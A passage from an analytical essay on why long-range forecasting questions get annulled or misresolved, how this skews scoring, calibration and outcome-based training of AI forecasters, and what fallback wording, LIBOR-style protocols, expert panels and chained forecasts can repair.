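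Bosse and colleagues give a historical annulment rate of about 8% for Metaculus, the only platform-wide rate in these sources. It isn't broken down by horizon, so it doesn't show whether ten-year questions are annulled more often than ten-week ones. The rate also depends on how one counts conditional questions and the older questions that Metaculus closed as Ambiguous. Since 8% lies within the interval for FutureSearch's questions, the sample of 100 doesn't firmly establish that the AI system did better.

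These numbers are too small to give a precise yearly rate. If we leave out the two questions that were broken from the start, one in 100 failed within about three months, or roughly 4% a year. But by the same statistical method that Bosse and colleagues use, a single failure is compatible with anything from about 1% to 20% a year. The shutdown was also an unusual event that threatened many questions at once. The same set included questions about coal's share of US electricity in October and fentanyl seizures at the border in November, both of which needed figures from federal agencies.

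Studies of accuracy over different horizons don't measure the loss of long questions, because they include only questions that resolved. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* analyses about 45,000 forecasts each from Metaculus and PredictionBook, an older and less formal forecasting site, with horizons of up to ten years. For Metaculus, its code keeps a question only if it resolved Yes or No. On PredictionBook, forecasts were slightly more accurate for questions with longer horizons, while Metaculus showed no clear relationship. Prieto also found no link between accuracy and the time from a question's closing to its resolution.

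Long questions may still be harder to forecast than short ones, despite these results. If the vaguest long questions are the ones that fail, the rest will be unusually clear and perhaps unusually easy to forecast. Nobody seems to have checked whether this explains the results.

### Ten years at a constant risk

Small yearly risks add up. If a question has the same chance *h* of being lost every year, its chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>. The rates in this table are illustrative, not measured.

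| Yearly chance of loss | Survive 5 years | Survive 10 years | Survive 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

The calculation is the same as for a source that may close or a judge who may die, except that *h* now covers every cause of loss. If *h* is 5% a year, about 60% of questions would still produce an answer after ten years.

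Even random losses would make it harder to find out who forecasts well. Suppose the true probability is 70% on every one of a set of independent questions, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first forecaster's expected lead in Brier score is only 0.01 per question, and the standard deviation of the difference is about nine times as large. It takes about 340 scored questions before the expected lead is twice its standard error. If each question had a 5% chance of being lost each year, somebody would have to open more than 560 ten-year questions to end up with about 340 to score.

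Random loss also weakens incentives. At these rates, a forecaster who would earn $100 for a good answer in ten years has a 40% chance of earning nothing. If the same contest includes questions that resolve next month, it makes sense to research those instead.

The yearly risk is unlikely to be constant, partly because some questions are already broken when they open, like two of the three that FutureSearch's expert annulled. These add a fixed loss that doesn't grow with the horizon, although people may notice it only when they try to resolve the question.

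Questions also differ in how likely they are to be lost. Suppose half the questions in a set have a 1% risk of being lost each year and the other half have a 9% risk. The average risk starts at 5%, but it falls over time because the riskier questions are lost faster. After twenty years, 48% of the questions would be left, compared with 36% if every question had a 5% risk. Extrapolating from the first two years would therefore overestimate later losses.

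For other questions the risk rises with age, as it does for AI benchmarks once models approach a perfect score. Losses also cluster, because one event can affect a whole group of questions on the same day, as the World Bank's new poverty line, OpenAI's new risk categories and the US shutdown each did. Two sets of questions with the same average risk could therefore lose very different shares of their questions over a decade, depending on whether such an event affected them.

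### When the answer affects the chance of loss

If questions are lost at random, the ones that remain are still a fair sample. The loss isn't random if a question is more likely to be lost when the true answer is Yes than when it is No, or the other way round. For example, if a country's government tends to withhold bad figures, a question about whether unemployment there will be above 10% in 2035 is more likely to be lost if the answer is Yes.

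Let *p* be the probability the forecaster gives to Yes, *a* the chance of annulment if the answer is Yes, and *b* the chance of annulment if it is No. The question has a probability *p*(1 − *a*) of ending as a scored Yes and (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) of ending as a scored No. Otherwise it produces no score, whatever the forecaster said.

If she reports *q*, the part of her expected Brier score that depends on her report is

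*p*(1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*q*².

Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives the report with the best expected score:

*q* = *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)].

This is the probability of Yes given that the question gets a score. It is the best report under any proper scoring rule, because such a rule rewards the correct probability for the cases it covers. Giving every forecaster the same fixed reward for annulled questions wouldn't change the best report, since the reward wouldn't depend on the forecast.

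For example, suppose the forecaster thinks high unemployment has a 30% probability, and expects a 50% chance of annulment if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. The formula gives 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.665), or about 0.18, so she scores best by forecasting 18% rather than the 30% she believes.

The same effect appears in track records. Out of 1,000 such questions, 300 would come out Yes and 700 No, but only 150 of the Yes questions would be scored, compared with 665 of the No questions. If a forecaster honestly said 30% every time, only 18% of her scored questions would resolve Yes, and a calibration chart would show her as biased towards Yes. Her average Brier score would be about 0.013 worse than that of a rival who said 18%, which is a bigger gap than the better forecaster's lead in the example of 70% against 60%.

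The best odds to report are the honest odds multiplied by the ratio of the two survival chances, (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*). If annulment is equally likely either way, this ratio is 1 and the honest forecast is still the best one to report, even if most of the questions are annulled.

The bias can also run towards Yes, as it did when OpenAI redrew its risk categories. Swapping the two annulment chances in the example raises the best report for a 30% event to about 45%. The smallpox question is the extreme case because it could never resolve No, so *b* is 1 and the formula gives 100% for any possible event.

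A reader who knew *a* and *b* could convert the 18% back to 30%. But usually nobody knows them, and forecasters may disagree about them. Some forecasters may not have considered annulment at all, so averaging everyone's forecasts would mix two kinds of probability.

### When the announced answer is wrong

A wrong resolution does different damage, because the question stays in the record with a false outcome. Suppose the resolver gets a fraction *e* of the answers wrong, regardless of which answer is true. If a forecaster believes the true answer is Yes with probability *p*, the best report is *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*, the probability that the resolver will *announce* Yes. With an error rate of 2%, a forecaster who is 99% sure of Yes should report 97%.

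This matters most under the logarithmic score, another common proper rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the announced outcome. Its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, work out the effect for questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster who never goes below a certain floor or above the matching ceiling scores better than one who always reports the true probability. For an error rate *e*, the best floor is 2*e*/(1 + 2*e*). FutureSearch's resolver confused Yes and No 2% of the time in the sample, and at that rate the best floor is about 4% and the best ceiling about 96%.

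Errors that lean one way are worse because they pull every forecast in the same direction. Bosse and colleagues found that AI resolvers struggled with events that the press would hardly have reported. One question was about whether the US Treasury would add at least five names linked to Venezuela to its sanctions list. The Gemini copies got it wrong because answering it required a database search. If a resolver answers No when a search finds nothing, and this happens for a fifth of the obscure events that did occur, a forecaster who thinks such an event is 50% likely gets the best expected score by reporting 40%.

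### Rewards for AI forecasters

These problems affect fairness and measurement for human forecasters, and they also shape the behavior of AI models trained on resolved questions. In outcome-based training, developers give a model an old question and information from before a cutoff date. The model outputs a probability, a scoring rule compares it with the known outcome to compute a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward answers more likely.

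A lost question gives no reward, so the model learns only from the questions that remain. On questions like the one about unemployment, training would push its forecasts towards 18%, even if nobody had decided to exploit the annulment rule. A wrong resolution gives a false reward. Many of these studies use the GRPO algorithm, in which the model answers the same question several times and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If the true answer is No but the data record it as Yes, training will reinforce the worst forecasts in the group. Sampling more answers doesn't help, because they are all scored against the same false outcome.

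In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse a closely related distortion. The standard form of GRPO also divides each reward by the spread of rewards within the group. They prove that this division can shift the forecast a model learns to give, because it changes the weight of each possible outcome. Selective annulment also reweights the outcomes, by each one's chance of surviving. Ye and colleagues could fix their problem by removing the division from the algorithm, but nobody can correct for annulments in the same way if the annulled questions are no longer in the data.

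Forecasting datasets usually leave out questions without a clear resolution. For example, *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026), a study of why AI forecasts go wrong, collects closed markets from Polymarket and drops every one whose resolution is missing, ambiguous or something other than Yes or No.

The studies that train models start from similar data:

- Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used 10,000 Polymarket questions and picked a random forecast date for each, between its opening and its scheduled close.
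- Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, had an AI model write questions from news articles. A second model rejected 60% of them, mostly because the article didn't clearly settle the answer.
- Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, also generated questions from news. A fixed AI model looked up the outcomes, and they discarded any question that it couldn't resolve with high confidence.
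- Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, took resolved Polymarket questions with at least $5,000 in trades and a price between 10 and 90 cents at the cutoff date.

Ye and colleagues took their questions from *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a collection of resolved Polymarket events that each lasted at least eight days. The collection includes only events with enough evidence in its news archive.

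| Study | Questions used in training | Time from forecast to resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000, plus 100,000 synthetic ones in a second run | Varies with the life of the market |
| Chandak and colleagues | About 52,000 | News evidence stops a month before resolution |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 5,120 | Days to several weeks |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 | Median of 8 days |
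| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 | 7 to 90 days |

Dropping unclear questions is sensible, since keeping them would reward the model for guessing an arbitrary answer, but it also has side effects. Questions written from news articles are mostly about things that happened, because newspapers seldom report that something didn't happen. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that shuts down early in 2025. In 2024, a forecaster could reasonably have tried to predict its revenue for the third quarter of 2025, and the right answer would have been zero. But few journalists write about a closed company's quarterly revenue, so the question is unlikely to appear in the training data, which would mostly cover companies that survived.

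Polymarket data have the opposite weakness. The platform almost always produces a winner, so a contested ruling like the one on the Hezbollah truce can enter a training set as an ordinary Yes. A model that read the rules the way the losing trader did would then get a low reward. Such rulings are rare and probably have little effect on a training run as a whole, but a single event can count several times. Ye and colleagues have their model forecast each event on an average of nearly four dates and score every forecast against the same outcome.

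A few wrong outcomes can also decide which model comes first in a test. On 265 questions, the model that Afifi and colleagues trained had a Brier score of 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better). If three of those questions had resolved wrongly, and the trained model had been ten percentage points closer to the false answer on each, correcting the outcomes would move the gap by about 0.0023, enough to put Opus ahead. The trained model's margin was larger on the questions where traders were most uncertain, but there were only 104 of those.

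Questions that aren't due yet distort training data much as annulled ones do. Paleka and colleagues found the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a dataset of questions that had resolved by January 2024. Only a Yes could have resolved that early, so a forecaster can infer the answer from its presence there. They estimate that at least 3.8% of that dataset consists of questions that resolved early, and that at least 10% of another dataset is trivial for the same reason. Dillon had noticed the same pattern among Metaculus questions about dates, where six of the seven that had resolved did so earlier than forecasters expected.

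Their remedy is to keep a question only if *every* possible answer could have been checked by now. Turtel and colleagues (2025) did roughly this for their test set, which they restricted to questions originally scheduled to close before they collected the data. They describe no such restriction for the 10,000 training questions, so the training may have rewarded the model for expecting things to happen early. The rule also deals only with questions that aren't due yet, so questions that came due but could not be resolved are still missing.

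None of these studies trains a model on questions with horizons of several years, and current methods make that difficult. Developers want outcomes that the model can't already know from its training text, so they use events from after its release. Ye and colleagues started from a model released in July 2025 and trained it on forecasts dated from August 2025 to February 2026. A ten-year question asked in 2025 would not have given a reward until 2035, long after people had stopped using the model. Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained on questions in date order. Paleka and colleagues argue that this gives a model practice only in short-range forecasting, because when it reaches a later question, it has already learned from events shortly before that question.

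A model trained this way encounters almost no question drift, because statistical agencies seldom change their methods and named sources seldom close within eight days. Its training has therefore not rewarded it for considering whether a question's source will still exist in 2040 or its definitions will still apply. Some forecasting skill may carry over to long questions. Chandak and colleagues report that training made their model's long-term predictions more consistent with one another, though consistent predictions can be wrong.

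Two recent approaches avoid waiting for outcomes. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trains a model on unresolved events, using market prices in place of outcomes. A question that later fails can still provide a reward, but the model learns to match traders, including their expectations about how the question will be ruled on. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, call outcome-based rewards slow and noisy. They instead reward the quality of the model's reasoning under a five-part rubric that ignores the outcome. The resulting model got better Brier scores on two benchmarks than agents based on much larger models. This is good evidence that the rubric rewards useful habits on short-range questions, but their own benchmark uses events due the next day. It is much harder to check whether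 the same habits help with a question about 2040, because that would require resolved long-range questions.

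## How much can wording fixed in advance repair?

Question writers can prepare for some of these losses by saying in the criteria what happens if a source closes, allowing several sources, or explaining what they want to learn. This makes a question less likely to be lost, but its answer may not tell anyone what they wanted to know. Similar wording has been tested in long-term financial contracts, because many relied on an interest rate that has since ended.

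### "Reported/estimated"

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment for regularly updated forecasts of cases and deaths. Open Philanthropy's announcement, *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, invited suggestions for more questions, especially from people who could state them precisely enough for someone to decide the answer later.

One of the commissioned questions was how many cases would be "reported/estimated" as of 31 March 2021, based on "reporting and estimates" by Johns Hopkins University, which ran a widely used online dashboard of case numbers. David Manheim, a researcher who writes about forecasting, uses it as an example of wording that seemed clear at first. Because tests were scarce, confirmed cases were far below any good estimate of how many people had caught the virus. Once this became obvious, forecasters spent part of their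 time arguing about which number would count.

Suppose the reported total were 30 million and the estimate 90 million, and the question was whether the answer would exceed 60 million. A forecaster who knew both numbers, but had no idea which one Good Judgment would use, could do no better than to forecast 50%. That gives a Brier score of 0.25, the same as for someone who says 50% because they know nothing about the epidemic.

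Later questions were much tighter. Good Judgment Open's *How many confirmed cases of COVID-19 in the U.S. will be reported*, about one week in March 2021, specifies a Johns Hopkins data file and the calculation. On or after 4 April, the resolver opens the file, adds up the column for 27 March and subtracts the total of the column for 20 March. Estimates clearly don't count. The wording still leaves small gaps, because it sets no deadline for opening the file and Johns Hopkins could correct its totals after 4 April. If a state reported a backlog of old cases that week, the subtraction would also count them as new. The result is only a rough guide to how many people were catching the virus.

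### Three ways to write the question

The strictest option is to use the last number the dashboard displays by the deadline. If the dashboard closes, or replaces its number with a range, the last number before the change counts. Manheim points out that the forecast is then partly about whether something will end the question early. As with any question about what one source will report, even a forecaster with no doubts about the epidemic has to allow for the chance that the dashboard will close. The dashboard lasted past this question's deadline, but Johns Hopkins stopped updating it in March 2023, so a five-year version would have resolved to the last number displayed then.

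The question writer can also list a fallback for each failure they can foresee. In Manheim's version, if the dashboard shows a range or several figures, the resolver uses the highest. If the dashboard closes, the resolver asks its staff for a final number. If they don't reply or can't agree, the resolver projects the total with a linear regression on the last month of data.

Even this last step is ambiguous, because the line could be fitted to the running total or to the daily numbers. Suppose new cases rose steadily from 100,000 to 200,000 a day in the final month. A line fitted to the running total would add about 13 million cases over the next 90 days, while a line fitted to the daily numbers would continue the growth and add more than 31 million. Long fallback lists also take time to apply. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would need more than about 15 minutes of an administrator's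 time to resolve, and writing to a university and running a regression would take longer.

The criteria could refer to the "best published estimate" of infections instead of naming one source. Manheim considers this wording fairly unambiguous and often more robust, because it allows for sources that don't exist yet. But someone may then have to decide which estimate is best.

A statement of intent can help with that decision. One sentence saying that the question is about infections, whether or not a test confirmed them, would have settled most of the argument over "reported/estimated". Without it, people resort to what Manheim calls tortuous readings, such as that "reported" takes priority because it comes first.

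The table compares the three wordings. It assumes that the asker wanted the number of infections by 31 March and included a statement of intent in the third version. Only one thing goes wrong in each row, so the reported total in the first two rows is still a fair count of infections.

| What goes wrong | Last number displayed | Listed fallbacks | Best published estimate of infections |
|---|---|---|---|
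| The dashboard closes in December | Gives an answer, but one that is three months old | Gives an answer, probably a good one if the staff reply | Gives a good answer if anyone else publishes an estimate |
| The dashboard switches to a range | Gives an answer from before the switch | Gives the top of the range, which may be too high | Gives roughly the right answer, but someone may have to pick a point in the range |
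| Reported and estimated totals diverge | Gives the reported total, which is the wrong number | Gives the right kind of number only if the dashboard also shows the estimate | Gives the right kind of number, but rival estimates may disagree |

The strictest wording always produces an answer, but never the one the asker wanted. The loosest wording comes closest, but people may disagree about how to resolve the question. If the asker had wanted to know what officials would report, the last row would be reversed, and the strictest wording would be exactly right. Writers therefore have to decide which quantity they care about before choosing between these devices, and the original question didn't specify one.

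### Partial answers

Some criteria allow an answer other than Yes or No. If rain stops a baseball game, for example, a question about the winner could resolve to the share of past games won by teams in the same position. With the score tied, that would be about 50%. This works for baseball because there are thousands of earlier games to count, but there is no such record for a pandemic or the arrival of advanced AI.

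Augur, a prediction market, lets people trade on whether a question will turn out to be invalid. Because forecasters then get a score whatever happens, they have no incentive to shade their forecasts when one answer makes annulment more likely. In the earlier example of a government that hides bad unemployment figures, an honest forecaster would put 15% on a valid Yes, 66.5% on a valid No and 18.5% on invalid. Readers still can't tell from these numbers that she thinks high unemployment is 30% likely, because they don't know how the 18.5% divides between the two answers.

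### Shared definitions and duplicate questions

Writers who define the same term separately tend to produce slightly different definitions. The AI Forecasting Dictionary is a shared list of terms that any question about AI can cite. Each entry should define its term and give examples of what counts and what doesn't.

According to the dictionary's *Guidelines*, its editions have version numbers. Adding a tag such as "ai-dict-v0.0.4" to a question fixes the edition, so later changes to the dictionary don't affect the question. Writers who use a term in their own sense should mark it with a ^. Links should lead to copies in the Internet Archive, which show what forecasters could read at the time.

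A writer may also leave the version number out of a tag, in which case the latest stable edition applies and forecasters take the risk that it will change. The edition shown on the site, 0.3.0, has a warning that it is not yet stable, so it is unclear which edition a tag without a number refers to.

Naming the edition that defines a term preserves the term's meaning, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will keep measuring what the term describes. For example, a question could have named the edition that defined OpenAI's old CBRN category, but OpenAI would still have stopped scoring models on it.

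The dictionary's *Best practices for question writing* also lists failures that clear definitions don't prevent. A question about whether a government will nationalise an AI lab could resolve Yes if the United States nationalised Ford to build cars, because Ford has a self-driving research division. Another example is a question about when a program with no built-in knowledge of Angry Birds will play it better than any human. Few people seem interested in the yearly contest, so the answer depends mostly on whether a capable team enters, and is weak evidence of how hard the game is.

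One commenter suggested to Manheim that platforms publish several nearly identical questions and grade each one literally. Careful traders could profit when a small difference in wording mattered, because careless ones would treat the questions alike. Manheim objected that this multiplies the work. He estimated that a couple of dozen people spending half an hour each on updates already costs thousands of dollars a week in their time. That seems high for one round of updates, which takes about 12 hours, or $1,200 at $100 an hour.

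His objection still holds against writing ten versions of every question. But two versions would have been worthwhile in the Johns Hopkins case, one for reported cases and one for estimated infections. Forecasters could have stopped arguing about the wording, and the difference between the two forecasts would have shown how many infections they expected testing to miss.

### Rules and principles

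In 2021 Manheim compared forecasting questions to accounting. American accounting standards try to cover every case with a detailed rule, while international standards rely more on principles, such as giving an accurate picture of a company's finances, and leave details for later. He sees a case for rules because people may not trust whoever would apply the principles, and because rules make decisions easier to predict. But rules are fragile, because any new law or financial product can open a loophole. Somebody has to keep updating them, and the updates make the system less predictable.

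This fragility is a bigger problem for long forecasting questions than for accounting. Standard setters can revise a rule that has stopped working, but forecasters on a question that resolves in 2045 are supposed to be able to rely on the text they first read.

Manheim's example was a question about whether Democrats will pass H.R. 2280, a gun control bill, with 51 votes in the Senate. The question is very precise, but it could resolve No because Congress put the same measures into another bill, or Yes even though the president later vetoed H.R. 2280. Manheim would rather ask whether the current Congress will enact "a bill such as H.R.2280" that limits or bans straw purchases, in which one person buys a gun for another. He admitted that this question is harder to resolve, since a law might contain only some of the measures.

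A forecaster who replied to him thought that uncertainty about resolutions would do more harm than occasional wrong answers. The forecaster had become much less comfortable using Polymarket after it, in their view, changed the criteria of a market on the US election. They also doubted that a flexible approach could work beyond a small group of like-minded people.

Manheim answered that intent should settle ambiguous wording but should not overrule clear wording. The forecaster replied that people disagree about what is clear, and mentioned a question that had seemed completely unambiguous to them and to its author, but not to another forecaster.

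Manheim's rule doesn't settle a case from his own writing, in which the criteria name a source that has stopped updating but still displays its last number and recommends a successor. The wording is clear, so the old number should stand. But Manheim argued in the original post that the real quantity should matter most in such cases, which favors the successor.

The critic is right that a statement of intent can't remove the need for judgement, because someone has to decide whether the wording is ambiguous. But over ten or twenty years, strict rules are predictable only if their writer foresaw what would happen. Neither side had data on how often each approach leads to disputes.

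### Contracts that relied on LIBOR

LIBOR was meant to reflect the interest rate at which large banks could borrow without collateral. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve convened a committee of financial firms, the Alternative Reference Rates Committee (ARRC), to find a replacement for the dollar version. ARRC's *Second Report* (2018) estimates that about $200 trillion of contracts relied on dollar LIBOR at the end of 2016, roughly ten times the yearly output of the US economy. This total counts the sums on which payments are calculated, not the much smaller payments themselves, and about 95% of it was in derivatives, such as swaps of fixed for variable interest payments. Yet the largest banks typically did less than $1 billion a day of the three-month borrowing that the most widely used dollar rate was supposed to measure.

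Most of these contracts had fallback clauses, but the clauses weren't intended for a permanent end to LIBOR. The table shows the usual terms ARRC found.

| Contract | Original fallback | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives on ISDA's standard terms | Ask a set of banks for quotes and average them | Banks would probably refuse, and with fewer than two quotes there was no rule |
| Business loans | Sometimes quotes first, then usually the prime rate or a similar rate | The prime rate was 4.5% when three-month LIBOR was near 2% |
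| Floating-rate notes (bonds with variable interest) | Ask for quotes, then keep the last published LIBOR | The variable rate would become fixed |
| Mortgages | The holder of the loan chooses a new rate | The terms usually didn't cover adjusting the margin added to it |

The clause in the floating-rate notes freezes the last interest rate, much as the wording discussed earlier freezes the dashboard's last number. The clause always produces a rate, but that rate no longer moves with the market, which was the reason investors bought the notes. Some notes had 70 years or more to run. Money market funds, which may not be allowed to hold long fixed-rate bonds, might have had to sell at a loss.

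The loan clause also produces an answer, but it can raise the borrower's interest rate. On a $10 million loan, a rise from 2% to 4.5% would cost the borrower an extra $250,000 a year if the margin stayed the same. Different fallbacks could also conflict. Some investment vehicles own business loans and pay for them by issuing notes. If LIBOR ended, the loans would switch to something like the prime rate, while the notes would stay fixed at the last LIBOR rate.

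Issuers couldn't easily correct the notes, because a change usually needed every holder's consent and issuers often couldn't find all the holders. In 2017 the UK regulator warned that LIBOR might end after 2021, but people kept signing contracts that used it. According to ARRC's *Progress Report* (2021), the total in such contracts had grown to $223 trillion, including $74 trillion in contracts that would still be running when the main dollar rates were due to end in June 2023.

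### What the protocol and the statute added

ISDA, the derivatives association, updated its standard definitions so that new contracts would have workable fallbacks from January 2021. For old contracts, ISDA (2020) launched a protocol that firms could sign to adopt the same fallbacks with other signatories. It had 257 signatories at launch and 13,540 by 12 March 2021. ISDA set no closing date and let non-members sign.

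For dollar contracts, the new fallback was the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US government debt. Lenders regularly made more than $700 billion of these loans each day, so the rate was based on plenty of data. SOFR doesn't include the risk that a bank will fail, so the protocol added a fixed margin to make up for the usual difference from LIBOR.

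The new fallbacks applied if LIBOR ended or if the UK regulator found that it no longer represented its market. The second condition was needed because a rate can still be published after it stops measuring its market. From 2022 the regulator required LIBOR's administrator to keep publishing some sterling and yen rates in "synthetic" form, while stating that they were not representative, according to the Federal Register (2023). A clause that applied only when publication stopped would not have covered these rates. Similarly, a forecasting question that names a statistic usually doesn't say what happens if the statistic keeps its name but no longer measures the same thing.

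The protocol worked only where both parties signed, so it was poorly suited to bonds with many holders. ARRC estimated that $1.9 trillion of bonds and similar securities would still be outstanding after June 2023, many with no workable way to switch. Congress passed a law in March 2022, and in its findings, in the U.S. Code's *Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR)* chapter, it warned of disruptive lawsuits over contracts without a practicable replacement rate.

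The section *LIBOR contracts* in the U.S. Code cancels any fallback that depends on asking banks for quotes or on an old LIBOR value. A SOFR-based rate chosen by the Federal Reserve takes over if no usable fallback is left, or if someone with the right under the contract to choose a replacement doesn't do so in time. Anyone who chooses the Federal Reserve's rate is protected from lawsuits over that choice. But the law leaves a clear fallback to the prime rate in place, even if it costs the borrower more, and lets parties agree in writing to opt out.

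Even this law needed clarifying. Some people would gain the right to choose a replacement rate only when LIBOR ended, and the law didn't specify whether they could choose one earlier. On a narrow reading, they would have had to wait until that day. The Federal Reserve settled the point in its rules, and added that the person choosing must have sole authority to do so.

### How far the comparison holds

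Both kinds of text had fallbacks written only for a short interruption. Polymarket's clause for a late inflation report had the same weakness when one month's figure was never published. In both cases, a precise rule could do more damage than no rule, because it forced people to accept a number unrelated to what they had wanted.

Lenders faced a choice between rules and principles similar to the one Manheim discusses. In 2019 ARRC offered two kinds of wording for new loans. The flexible kind let an agent propose a replacement rate after LIBOR ended, and lenders could object. The "hardwired" kind named the replacement and the adjustment in advance. In a sample of 691 loans, about 70% used some version of the flexible wording. By February 2021, after ARRC had recommended the hardwired version, more than half of new loans used it. Lenders probably found it easier to commit to a rule once they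 knew which rate was likely to replace LIBOR.

The comparison fails because a replacement serves a different purpose in a loan than in a forecasting question. Borrowers and lenders mainly want to avoid a sudden jump in payments, and SOFR plus a margin can prevent one even though it measures a different kind of borrowing. Someone who wants to know how many people caught COVID-19 needs a number that tracks infections. Adding a fixed amount to the number of positive tests would help only if the gap between positive tests and infections stayed steady, and the trouble arose because that gap grew.

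Contracts also have to continue. A platform can annul a question and forecasters lose only their scores, but a borrower with a 30-year loan still owes interest every quarter. That is why regulators persuaded banks to keep LIBOR going for years while most contracts expired, and Congress legislated for the rest. Forecasters can't expect either kind of help. Thousands of them also can't renegotiate a question the way two parties can renegotiate a loan, so a public question is most like a floating-rate note whose holders nobody can find.

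### What better wording can repair

Fixed wording works best for settling choices that already exist when the question opens. A writer can specify which year's prices a poverty line uses, which version of a benchmark counts, or whether "cases" means positive tests or infections. A formula for replacing missing data also works if it is complete. The US Treasury had such a formula when the October 2025 price index was never published. These repairs take only a few sentences, so there is little reason to leave them out.

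A clause that freezes the last value, or defaults to No when a source publishes nothing, turns the question into one about the source. Writers may want that if, for example, they work for a company planning for changes in official statistics, which might care more about what an agency will publish than about the underlying facts. For anyone else, annulling the question would often be better, because a missing answer misleads readers less than a wrong one. The usual mistake is to add such a clause for tidiness but keep a title about the underlying facts.

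"Best published estimate" and a statement of intent protect the original question better over long horizons, but they require someone's judgment. A sensible ten-year question would probably combine a precise rule for the ordinary case, a stated purpose, and a general fallback for anything the writer didn't foresee. It should also include a condition like the one in ISDA's protocol, which lets the fallback apply while the source still exists.

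Wording fixed in advance can't recover data that nobody collected, such as the answers to the October 2025 household survey. It also can't ensure that a question stays worth asking, as the 1910 example about declarations of war showed.

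## Can the judgement be left to a later panel, forecast or AI system?

A question writer can name a judge to interpret the question when it comes due, instead of trying to define every term for the next twenty years. By then, the judge will know which sources have closed and how the meanings of words have changed. The question about whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists makes him the judge. Other proposals rely on a panel, a later forecast or an AI system.

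### A standing panel of experts

In 2019, Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber proposed an AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of AI researchers whom any forecasting project could ask for a ruling. Metaculus' Resolution Councils each rule on a particular question on that site.

The council was meant for questions that literal wording handles badly. Suppose someone had predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program would reach superhuman skill at Othello purely by playing against itself. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go this way, suggests that the technology was ready, but nobody had used it to build a strong Othello player. The literal answer is therefore No, mainly because of what researchers chose to work on rather than what AI could do. The council could instead rule on whether someone with the technology of 2020 and a given budget would almost certainly have succeeded.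 A ruling like this could also help with Question 3479, on weakly general AI, since part of the remaining wait may be for somebody to run the tests.

The plan was for a panel of at least five members from different organisations, and perhaps twenty or more later. They would meet about once a quarter, go through a batch of questions and decide Yes-or-No cases by majority vote. Members wouldn't have to give reasons, but the organisers would publish the verdicts as guidance for later cases.

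Manheim objected that panels like this pass the problem of interpretation to someone else without solving it, and that forecasters end up predicting a vote. The organisers wanted to choose judges whose opinions are harder to predict than the event itself, so that studying the event is the easiest way to get a good score. That could work for the Othello question, but not for questions about how plausible a line of research will seem to the judges in three years, which the organisers also had in mind, because the event being forecast is then the judges' opinion.

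Anyone who wants a false verdict from a fixed panel of five has to win over three members. The organisers mentioned that they could instead draw the panel at random for each verdict. If four people in a pool of twenty are corrupt, a random panel of five has a corrupt majority only about 3% of the time. But a random draw doesn't protect against a bias that most of the pool shares, for instance if most AI experts in 2040 work for companies that would profit from announcing AGI.

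The council's first round was to last only about a year, so a question due in 2045 would go to people nobody has chosen yet. The published verdicts would help them rule consistently, but a Yes without reasons is little help with the next case.

### Today's forecast scored against a later one

A chain of forecasts divides one long wait into several shorter ones. Manheim's example is the price of gold in 2100. Forecasters today predict the 2030 market's forecast, forecasters in 2030 predict the 2040 market's forecast, and so on until somebody can look up the price. Each group gets its score at the next step.

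For a Yes-or-No question, the score can be the squared difference between today's probability and the later one. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 gives a 30% chance to some event happening by 2060. She thinks there is a 25% chance that news will raise the 2030 forecast to 60%, and a 75% chance that the 2030 forecast will fall to 20%. On average she expects it to be 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%, the same as her own forecast. If she expected better-informed people to give a higher number on average, she should already have raised hers. Her expected score is best when she reports the average she expects for the later forecast, so she does best by reporting her true 30%. The same argument applies when the 2030 forecast is scored against the 2040 one, and so on for later forecasts.

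A later forecast is also a less noisy target than the outcome. By the earlier calculation, it takes about 340 questions to distinguish a forecaster who correctly says 30% from one who says 40%. If the 2030 forecasts on all these questions move as in the example, about 48 are enough, because the possible later forecasts, 20% and 60%, are much closer together than the possible outcomes, 0 and 100%. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, tested a related method on data from a large geopolitical tournament. They scored forecasts immediately against a suitable stand-in for the outcome, and found this competitive with ordinary scoring when there were few questions.

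The argument requires the later forecasters to be calibrated and to know whatever today's forecaster knows. If she has evidence that will be forgotten by 2030, she scores best by shifting her forecast towards what people will believe without it.

An error at one link passes back to the first forecaster. Suppose the 2040 market will overrate every such event by ten percentage points. If the earlier forecasters foresee this, the best report in 2030 will be ten points too high, and the best report in 2026 will be 40% instead of 30%. If nobody foresees it until the 2030s, the 2030 market will still adjust, and an honest 2026 report of 30% will look like a mistake.

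Reinterpretation has the same effect. Suppose an event has a 30% probability under today's definition, but there is a 20% chance that people in the 2030s will adopt a broader definition, under which its probability is 80%. The best forecast today is then 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40%. A reader can't tell whether that number reflects a more likely event or a looser definition.

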